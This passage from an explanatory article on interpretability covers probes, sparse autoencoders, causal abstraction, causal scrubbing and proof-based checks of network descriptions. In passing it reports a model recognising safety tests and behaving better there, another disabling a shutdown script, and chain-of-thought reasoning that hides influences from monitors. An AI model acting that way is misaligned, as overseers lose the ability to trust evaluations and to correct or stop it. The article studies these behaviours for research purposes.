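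Peng and colleagues point to two successes of this kind. One project searched for concepts that predict the popularity of headlines or the party of a speaker in the US Congress. Another, by Anthropic, looked for the concepts a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem. Smith and colleagues also found their autoencoders helpful for this purpose, because the features revealed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in their data, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. The team removed these differences before comparing the methods, and this probably helped the linear probes.

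A false description does less harm here than in a detector, because the researcher tests each candidate before relying on it. Testing a wrong label wastes some time, but no test will reveal what is missing from an incomplete list. Simple methods can sometimes lead to the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder feature to discover that, in a standard dataset, machine-written texts tended to end with a full stop and human-written texts with a space. They later found that an ordinary probe, run over a large collection of text, also pointed to punctuation.

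### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

After their negative results, Smith and colleagues deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders but did not abandon them. In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal and would now choose whatever work seemed most likely to help make advanced AI safe.

The team calls the real goal of a project its *North Star*. That goal usually concerns future systems, so the team pairs it with a proxy task on present ones. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would make the researchers more confident of progress towards the North Star. By this standard, the team criticised its own 2024 work on improving the trade-off between the size of the remainder and the number of active features, because nobody knew how small the remainder had to be or what a smaller one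 would make possible.

Its main example is a problem Anthropic met when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in the usual tests had dropped to zero, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction that represented this awareness and subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had started from an urgent problem and solved part of it with one of the simplest tools available, which worked at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders.

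The team calls its preference for such tools *method minimalism*. It advises researchers to try asking the model, reading its reasoning, probing and steering before they build anything complicated. They may follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, but should then show that their findings help with some task. The team argues that more of the field should work this way, though it does not want everyone to abandon reverse-engineering.

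### Objections and replies

A proxy task can diverge from the goal it stands for. The DeepMind team describes a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning, such as "I should lie now". It might do perfectly on a benchmark and miss every careful deception. In the deployment example, this would be like measuring the detector where it catches 80 per cent of faults and using it where it catches 20 per cent. The team's answer is to keep looking for ways the task could diverge from the goal and to replace the task when it does, but this works only if someone thinks of the difference in time.

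The Sonnet 4.5 case has a similar weakness. If the subtracted direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, removing it could have caused the bad behaviour rather than revealed it. The team considers this unlikely but agrees that researchers need to check. A higher rate of misaligned behaviour is not enough to tell which explanation is correct, because it would be expected under both.

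Others object that usefulness is not the same as understanding. A linear probe may catch nearly every harmful request without anyone knowing what it responds to. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This definition accommodates both sides. The probe doesn't meet it because its users need no knowledge of the mechanism. An elegant account of a circuit doesn't meet it either if nobody can use the account to predict behaviour or achieve anything else practical.

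The pragmatists reply that a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher who thinks they know how a model works can predict the effect of a new intervention and see whether it happens. In another test, one group trains a hidden goal into a model and a second group tries to find it. A correct account helps researchers do well on such tests, but the tests cover only the predictions that somebody chooses to check.

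Some critics also doubt that anyone can plan important discoveries around short-term tasks. They point out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research sometimes leads to the largest advances, and its members disagree about how much of it to support. The team thinks interpretability researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, and that another pragmatic project is therefore likely to add more than another ambitious one.

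Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues that researchers should keep aiming for a full understanding of networks. He says that outward behaviour may not distinguish a model with good intentions from one that is only pretending, but that understanding the mechanism could. He compares this to using a debugger to see a program's actual state instead of guessing from a few printed values. He also expects such understanding to carry over better to future systems, or at least to give a warning before a method stops working. He and his colleagues have trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, and found that simple tasks depend on much smaller circuits in these models.

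The deployment example shows how much this second argument could be worth. Suppose a detector based on a correct account of the mechanism catches only 70 per cent of faults, but does so in all conditions, with the same 10 per cent of false alarms. It is worth 5.1 everywhere. The original detector is worth 6.1 in familiar conditions and 0.1 in new ones. If a share $q$ of future uses takes place in new conditions, the first detector has the higher average value when

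$$5.1 > 6.1(1-q) + 0.1q,$$

which is true if $q$ is more than one sixth. A benchmark made up entirely of familiar cases would favour the other detector every time.

The evidence on whether present methods provide such robustness is mixed. Sparse autoencoders were expected to generalise better than plain probes because their features were supposed to be closer to the model's own concepts, but they generalised worse in the tests by Kantamneni and DeepMind. This counts against the autoencoders more than against understanding as a goal, since the features may not have been the model's own concepts. Beckmann and colleagues' study of the taxi model supports the ambitious approach more strongly, because looking inside the model let them correct a mistaken diagnosis of its errors. However, they knew the true map of Manhattan and were studying a model that did only one task.

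The DeepMind team doubts that such success will extend to a complete account of a large model. It thinks networks combine some clear structure, which explains their most important behaviour, with a long tail of messy heuristics that nobody has made much progress on. Othello-GPT's many partial rules are a small-scale example of such heuristics. The team would rather find out how much researchers can achieve by understanding the clear structure. This is reasonable if the remaining heuristics rarely affect the decisions at stake, but researchers cannot be sure of that without describing them.

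### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, text in which they work through a problem before answering. It is the easiest simplified description of a model's computation to obtain, because anyone can read it. It omits nearly everything that happens in the activations, and it may also include reasons that played no part in the answer. In a common test, researchers add a hint about the answer to a question. Models often change their answer to match the hint without mentioning it in the chain of thought.

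METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful and still highly informative. When METR changed the hints so that models had to work through several steps to use them, the models' reasoning almost always showed those steps. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out the intermediate results. METR also found that another language model could usually detect from the reasoning whether the first had used a hint, even without an explicit statement in the reasoning. Developers therefore have more reason to rely on the text to catch complicated plans than to find out whether a job applicant's name influenced a decision.

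Reading a model's reasoning can also suggest an experiment. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. In its reasoning, the model seemed confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. This result supports confusion as the explanation much better than the reasoning alone could, and the experiment required no access to the model's activations.

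This kind of description stays useful only if models keep writing down the steps that matter. OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in September 2026, so a monitor that worked on earlier models may catch less on newer ones.

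## Checking a simplified description against the network itself

A description of a network can help with a task and still be wrong about how the network computes its answers. Researchers check the description by intervening on the network. Networks suit such experiments unusually well because, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers can measure and alter every part of a network precisely, which nobody can do with a brain, an economy or the weather.

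### Replacing one step of a calculation

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes the steps inside a more complicated system. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network first computes $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$. Correct answers can't confirm this, because a network that added $b$ and $c$ first would give the same ones. The researcher can test it with a swap:

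1. Choose the part of the network's activations that supposedly holds $S$.
2. Run the network on $(4, 5, 6)$ and save that part.
3. Run the network on $(1, 2, 3)$, replacing that part with the saved one.
4. Compare the output with the prediction. According to the description, $S$ is now $4 + 5 = 9$ and $c$ is still 3, so the output should be 12.

This is activation patching with an exact prediction of the result, which Geiger and colleagues call an *interchange intervention*. One swap might match the prediction by luck, so researchers try many. If each of the three numbers is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ways to pair them. The table shows what would happen if the chosen activations held different values.

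| What the activations hold | Output after the swap above | Matches over all million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 | 100% |
| Only $a$ | 9 | 10% |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 10% |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6.7% |

The last column is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. If $x$ is the input the network runs on, $x'$ the input that supplies the replacement, $N$ the network and $D$ the description, it is

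$$P\big(N_{L\leftarrow x'}(x) = D_{S\leftarrow x'}(x)\big),$$

where $L$ is the part of the activations that researchers have matched to $S$. The score depends on which pairs they test. If $x$ and $x'$ are always the same input, nothing changes, and the score only shows how often the description gives the same answers as the network. On a yes-or-no task, a wrong description can match half the time by chance.

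Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that classify how two sentences are related, for example whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT, an early language model, got 88 per cent of new examples right, and an older recurrent design got 46 per cent. The researchers had generated the correct answers with an algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results. Swaps showed that BERT partly followed the algorithm's steps, which a probe alone could not have established, but the researchers found no such structure in the recurrent network.

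### Finding where a step takes place

A failed swap may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong activations. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that a test of the wrong match can miss structure that is really there. *Distributed alignment search* therefore looks for the right place automatically. It allows for the possibility that many neurons jointly represent a variable, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along certain directions. If $h$ and $h'$ are the activations from the two runs, the new activation is

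$$h + RR^{\top}(h' - h),$$

where the columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length one. Training adjusts $R$ until the network's outputs match the description's predictions as often as possible. According to Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, this search has made swaps practical in large language models.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used it to study a real version of the addition example. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it held only their total. Between those layers, "add the first two numbers first" was more accurate than the other two orders, but only partly right. The description "this layer holds the total" passed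 perfectly at every layer, but this is much less impressive than it sounds because the description leaves out how the network reached the total.

Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the network works differently for different inputs. They combined several descriptions, specified which inputs each one applied to, and gave no account of intermediate steps for the remaining inputs. They found that they could explain more inputs only by accepting a lower accuracy score.

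### Replacing everything that should not matter

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the non-profit AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a different test. Researchers make every replacement that should be harmless if the description is correct, and check that the network still performs well, rather than changing $S$ and checking that the answer changes correctly.

Suppose again that the network is adding $(1, 2, 3)$. According to the description, only the value of $S$ matters at one point in the calculation, so researchers can take the activation for $S$ from any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as $(3, 0, 8)$. They can also replace every activation that the description doesn't mention with one from a random input. If the description is correct, the output should still be 6. The procedure starts at the output and works backwards, making a fresh replacement for each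 step the description mentions, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs.

Redwood Research replaces activations with those from other inputs instead of setting them to zero, which is a simpler way to disable part of a network. The claim being tested is usually that an activation carries no relevant information, not that later layers could work without it. Zero may be a value that those layers never otherwise receive, so it could disrupt them for reasons unrelated to that claim.

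The score compares three levels of prediction error:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{scrubbed}}}{E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $E_{\text{original}}$ is the error of the unmodified network, $E_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its error after all the replacements, and $E_{\text{random}}$ is its error when researchers shuffle the correct answers. A description that preserves everything scores 100 per cent.

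Redwood Research first tested a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The team believed that two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. When the team added details of how the first two heads work, the description recovered 88 per cent of performance. It recovered 84 per cent with details of the third head instead, and only 72 per cent with both. A more detailed description allows more replacements, so an error in it is more likely to show up.

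The team also studied *induction heads*, which help a language model continue repeated text. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once and the model reads "Ada" again, the heads raise the probability of "Lovelace". The standard account of these heads recovered 35 per cent of performance. This rose to 86 per cent after the team revised it to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include more routes for information.

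Nobody has a good way to decide whether such a score is high enough. One of the authors later admitted in a comment on the post to being confused about what the percentages meant. An account that recovers half of a network's performance might be right apart from minor factors, or it might be basically wrong. An author also wrote in a comment that the low scores had persuaded the team to abandon interpretability research, and recommended judging methods by how well they do on practical tasks. The DeepMind team later adopted much the same policy.

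### How the two tests differ

Suppose the network ignores the activations that supposedly hold $S$ and computes the sum elsewhere. A single interchange intervention reveals this, because the output stays at 6 when it should become 12. If researchers scrub only the activations that supposedly hold $S$, the output also stays at 6, as the description predicts. The activations that really hold the sum are unimportant according to the description, so scrubbing later replaces them with random ones, which reveals the mistake.

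Causal scrubbing is better than the interchange test for checking whether a description is complete. It also gives one score for the whole description, although in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the description's size. The interchange test is more direct when researchers want to know what one part of a network represents, because they can give that part a new value and predict the result.

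A vague description can pass scrubbing without explaining anything. If every detail of the input is claimed to matter at every step, no replacements are allowed and the description scores 100 per cent. Both tests also judge a description by the network's final output, so they may accept an imaginary step if it doesn't affect that output.

An inaccurate description can pass because of the test data. If every bracket sequence in a test set that starts with an opening bracket also has an even length, scrubbing can't show whether a head detects the opening bracket or the even length. Redwood Research gives a less obvious case, in which a network uses a heuristic that does not always apply and a second mechanism that restrains it. If the heuristic works on every test input, the second mechanism only worsens the network's performance on the test. A description that omits this mechanism will score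 well on these inputs but fail to predict what the network does on others.

### Networks with a planted circuit

Researchers can check whether a test distinguishes good descriptions from bad ones by applying it to a network whose mechanism they already know. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of a very small network by hand. The network receives two pairs of shapes and outputs yes if both pairs match or if neither does. By design, one group of neurons compares the first pair and another compares the second. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 531,441 ways to run the network on one input while taking the results of the two comparisons from other inputs. The network gave the predicted output every time.

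In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, which automates this for longer algorithms. A researcher writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, and Tracr compiles it into weights. The researcher can then apply an interpretability method to the network and compare the result with the program. However, each variable in a compiled network normally has its own directions in activation space. Many features overlap in a trained network, so a method that works on compiled networks may still fail there.

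Another approach is to train a network to follow a chosen algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does this by performing swaps during training and penalising the network whenever its output differs from the algorithm's. The network might still do some of the work outside the intended circuit. To discourage this, Rohan Gupta and colleagues also penalised any influence on the output from parts outside the circuit when they built InterpBench (2024), a collection of trained transformers with known circuits. Besides small programs of the kind Tracr compiles, the collection includes a larger circuit for *indirect object identification*, a task in which a model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

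These networks' weights look more like an ordinary model's, but people still design their algorithms. A method that recovers a neat planted circuit may do worse on a network like Othello-GPT, which learned its own collection of partial rules.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), compares methods on four tasks, using five models that are mostly ordinary language models. One part tests how well a method finds a circuit, meaning the components and connections that matter for a task. Evaluators take circuits of several sizes, measure how well each preserves the model's behaviour, and combine the results into one score. The other part tests whether a method can find where the model represents a particular variable. Evaluators score the method by changing the variable there and checking the output.

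The best methods for finding circuits either estimated the effect of each component or trained a mask that switches components on and off. Distributed alignment search was best at finding variables. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons, which require no training to find. This agrees with the autoencoders' disappointing results on practical tasks. But distributed alignment search learns from examples of the variable, and its training goal closely resembles the benchmark's score, so it has an advantage over an autoencoder that isn't trained to find a particular variable.

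A public competition later in the year used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions substantially improved results on finding variables. But most of the benchmark's models have no planted circuit, so a higher score shows that a method's interventions work better without showing that it has found the mechanism the model normally uses.

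### Simplified versions that fail on new inputs

Some descriptions have matched a network closely and still led researchers to wrong conclusions. In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on several tasks, including bracket sequences and code completion, and held back certain kinds of input, such as brackets nested more deeply than any in training. They then ran simplified versions of the networks, made by keeping only a few dimensions of the activations or by sorting the activations into clusters.

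The simplified versions imitated the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on new ones. In some cases the original network handled the new inputs correctly and its simplified version did not. In others, the simplified version did better than the original, so anyone who relied on it would have overestimated the network.

Suppose a network uses a separate direction for each of 20 depths of nesting, but researchers derive their simplified description from texts nested at most ten deep. A description that keeps only the ten directions these texts use will work perfectly on them but fail at depth 11. Testing it on more texts like these would not reveal the problem.

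### Interventions that open an unused route

Also in 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that a swap can produce exactly the right output by a route the network does not normally use. Take a network that simply repeats its input $x$. It has three internal numbers, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The network always computes its answer through $h_3$. It also encodes $x$ in $h_1$, but nothing uses $h_1$. A nonzero $h_2$ would affect later layers, but $h_2$ is always zero.

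Suppose a researcher claims that the network stores $x$ along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. To test this, they run the network on 3 and replace the part of the activation along this direction with the corresponding part from a run on 7. The activation changes from $(3, 0, 3)$ to $(5, 2, 3)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 3 = 7$, as the claim predicts. The output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent.

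Yet the swap never changed $h_3$. It changed $h_2$ by an amount that depended on the record in $h_1$, which doesn't affect the output, and so activated a pathway that is inactive in every ordinary run. An engineer who concluded that the network didn't need $h_3$ and removed it would get an output of 0 for every input. The researcher could have noticed the problem by swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately, since neither swap changes the output. Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in language models, in indirect object identification and factual recall.

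Several researchers who had developed distributed alignment search, including Zhengxuan Wu and Atticus Geiger, published a reply in early 2024. They showed that some intuitively good explanations also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also argued that the illusions seen in real models came from how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its directions, though they agreed that the examples had helped the field. The dispute matters less to someone who only wants to control the output. In the small network above, the chosen direction controls the output perfectly, but it would be a mistake to treat this as evidence of how the network normally works.

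### Interpretable features in a random network

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether its features make sense. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. These autoencoders' features scored about as high for interpretability on an automated test as those from trained transformers, and other common quality measures were broadly similar.

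Even a random network passes on information about the input word, so a feature can respond reliably to "river" and receive a sensible label. The label may be correct, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned a concept or uses one to choose its output. Researchers who study autoencoders can guard against this mistake by comparing their results with those from an untrained network, as in the Othello experiments.

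### When several descriptions pass

More than one description may pass even a well-designed test. In another 2025 paper, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as "exactly one of $p$ and $q$ is true". One way to compute this is to check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for "$p$ but not $q$" and "$q$ but not $p$", and answer yes if either holds.

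In an exhaustive search of tiny networks, several different circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the search started from an algorithm instead, more than one algorithm passed the causal tests, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network. These results do not show how common the problem is in large networks, but a large network has far more possible circuits.

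Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary if researchers only want to predict and control a network. Two circuits that predict the same outputs are equally good for that purpose. The choice between them matters once someone uses a circuit for a new purpose, such as deciding which neurons they can safely delete.

### When almost any description passes

The definition of causal abstraction lets researchers use any function to match activations to variables, so a variable need not lie along a straight line in activation space. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently complicated function can match any network to any algorithm, so the test is uninformative without limits on the function.

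The addition example shows why. Suppose that at some layer the network has not added anything, but its activations still differ for every input. A complicated function can identify the input $(1, 2, 3)$ from the activations, compute $1 + 2$ itself, and output $S = 3$. To set $S$ to 9, it can replace the activations with those for $(4, 5, 3)$. The network then outputs 12, and the description passes the test even though the function did the addition. In an experiment on indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

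Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear functions, as distributed alignment search does. That makes the test much harder to pass, but it relies on the linear representation hypothesis, a simplifying assumption behind many of the descriptions being tested. If a swap fails, the description may be wrong, or the network may store the variable in some other form, such as on a circle, as some models do with numbers. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues consider it too restrictive to assume linearity from the start. They would rather let researchers choose the units of analysis freely and test whether each choice works. But Sutter and colleagues' result means this freedom needs some other limit.

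Even a linear matching function can do some of the computation that the description attributes to the network. Suppose a network stores $a$, $b$ and $c$ along three separate directions and adds them in one step at the end. A swap along the direction halfway between those for $a$ and $b$ still gives 12. The description "first $a + b$, then $c$" therefore passes every linear test, although the network never computes $a + b$ as a separate step.

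The improvements from non-linear methods in the 2025 competition may therefore have come from finding variables that a linear search misses, or from the more powerful functions computing more of the answer themselves. Researchers can distinguish between the two by fitting the same kind of function to a random network, or to an algorithm they know to be wrong. If the score is just as high, the original result is weak evidence about the network.

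### Turning a description into a proof

All these tests use a sample of inputs or replacements, so they can miss rare failures. Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter check in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They use a description of a network to prove that its accuracy on a given distribution of inputs is at least a certain figure. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the main component as a *verifier*, a program that takes the network's weights and the description and returns this guaranteed minimum. A good description should make the minimum high and the proof short.

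Suppose a network has to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Anyone can prove how accurate it is by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, without understanding how it works. Now suppose a researcher believes that the network pays attention mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A verifier can then work with only 4,096 pairs of numbers. It checks how strongly the network prefers the larger number in each pair, and how well it copies each number.

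To turn these checks into a guarantee, the verifier has to assume the worst about everything else. Let $p$ be the share of attention on the largest number. Suppose that copying this number gives the right answer a lead of at least 10 points over any other when $p = 1$, and that attention to the other numbers can reduce the lead by at most 20. The lead is then at least

$$10p - 20(1 - p).$$

If $p = 0.9$, the lead is at least 7, so the network must be right. If $p = 0.6$, the formula only guarantees a lead of at least $-2$. The network may still be right, but the verifier has to count the input as a possible error. A description that captures more of what the network does requires fewer worst-case assumptions, so the guaranteed minimum accuracy rises. Gross and colleagues tested the method on one-layer transformers that pick the largest number in a list, and found that they could measure how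 faithful a description was by how close the guaranteed accuracy came to the true accuracy.

The main obstacle to a proof is the part of a network that no description explains. Causal scrubbing replaces this part with random samples, whose effects often cancel out, but a proof can't rely on them cancelling. If ten unexplained terms can each raise or lower the lead by 1 at random, their combined effect is typically about 3, but a proof has to allow for 10, which is enough to eliminate a lead of 7. Gross and colleagues call such terms *structureless errors*, and they compound as a network gets larger.

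The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had only attention heads, without the MLPs that make up much of a real language model. The researchers could not significantly shorten one part of the proof, and the proofs themselves did not lead to new insights into how the networks work. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two follow-up papers, from 2024 and 2025, but a guarantee for a large language model would still have to overcome the build-up of unexplained errors. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. This would make the method easier to apply to larger networks, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

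Even a strict proof covers only the distribution of inputs named in it. For a network that finds the largest of four numbers, that distribution can include every input the network will ever receive. Nobody can write down such a distribution for a general-purpose language model, because its developers can't say in advance everything it will be used for.
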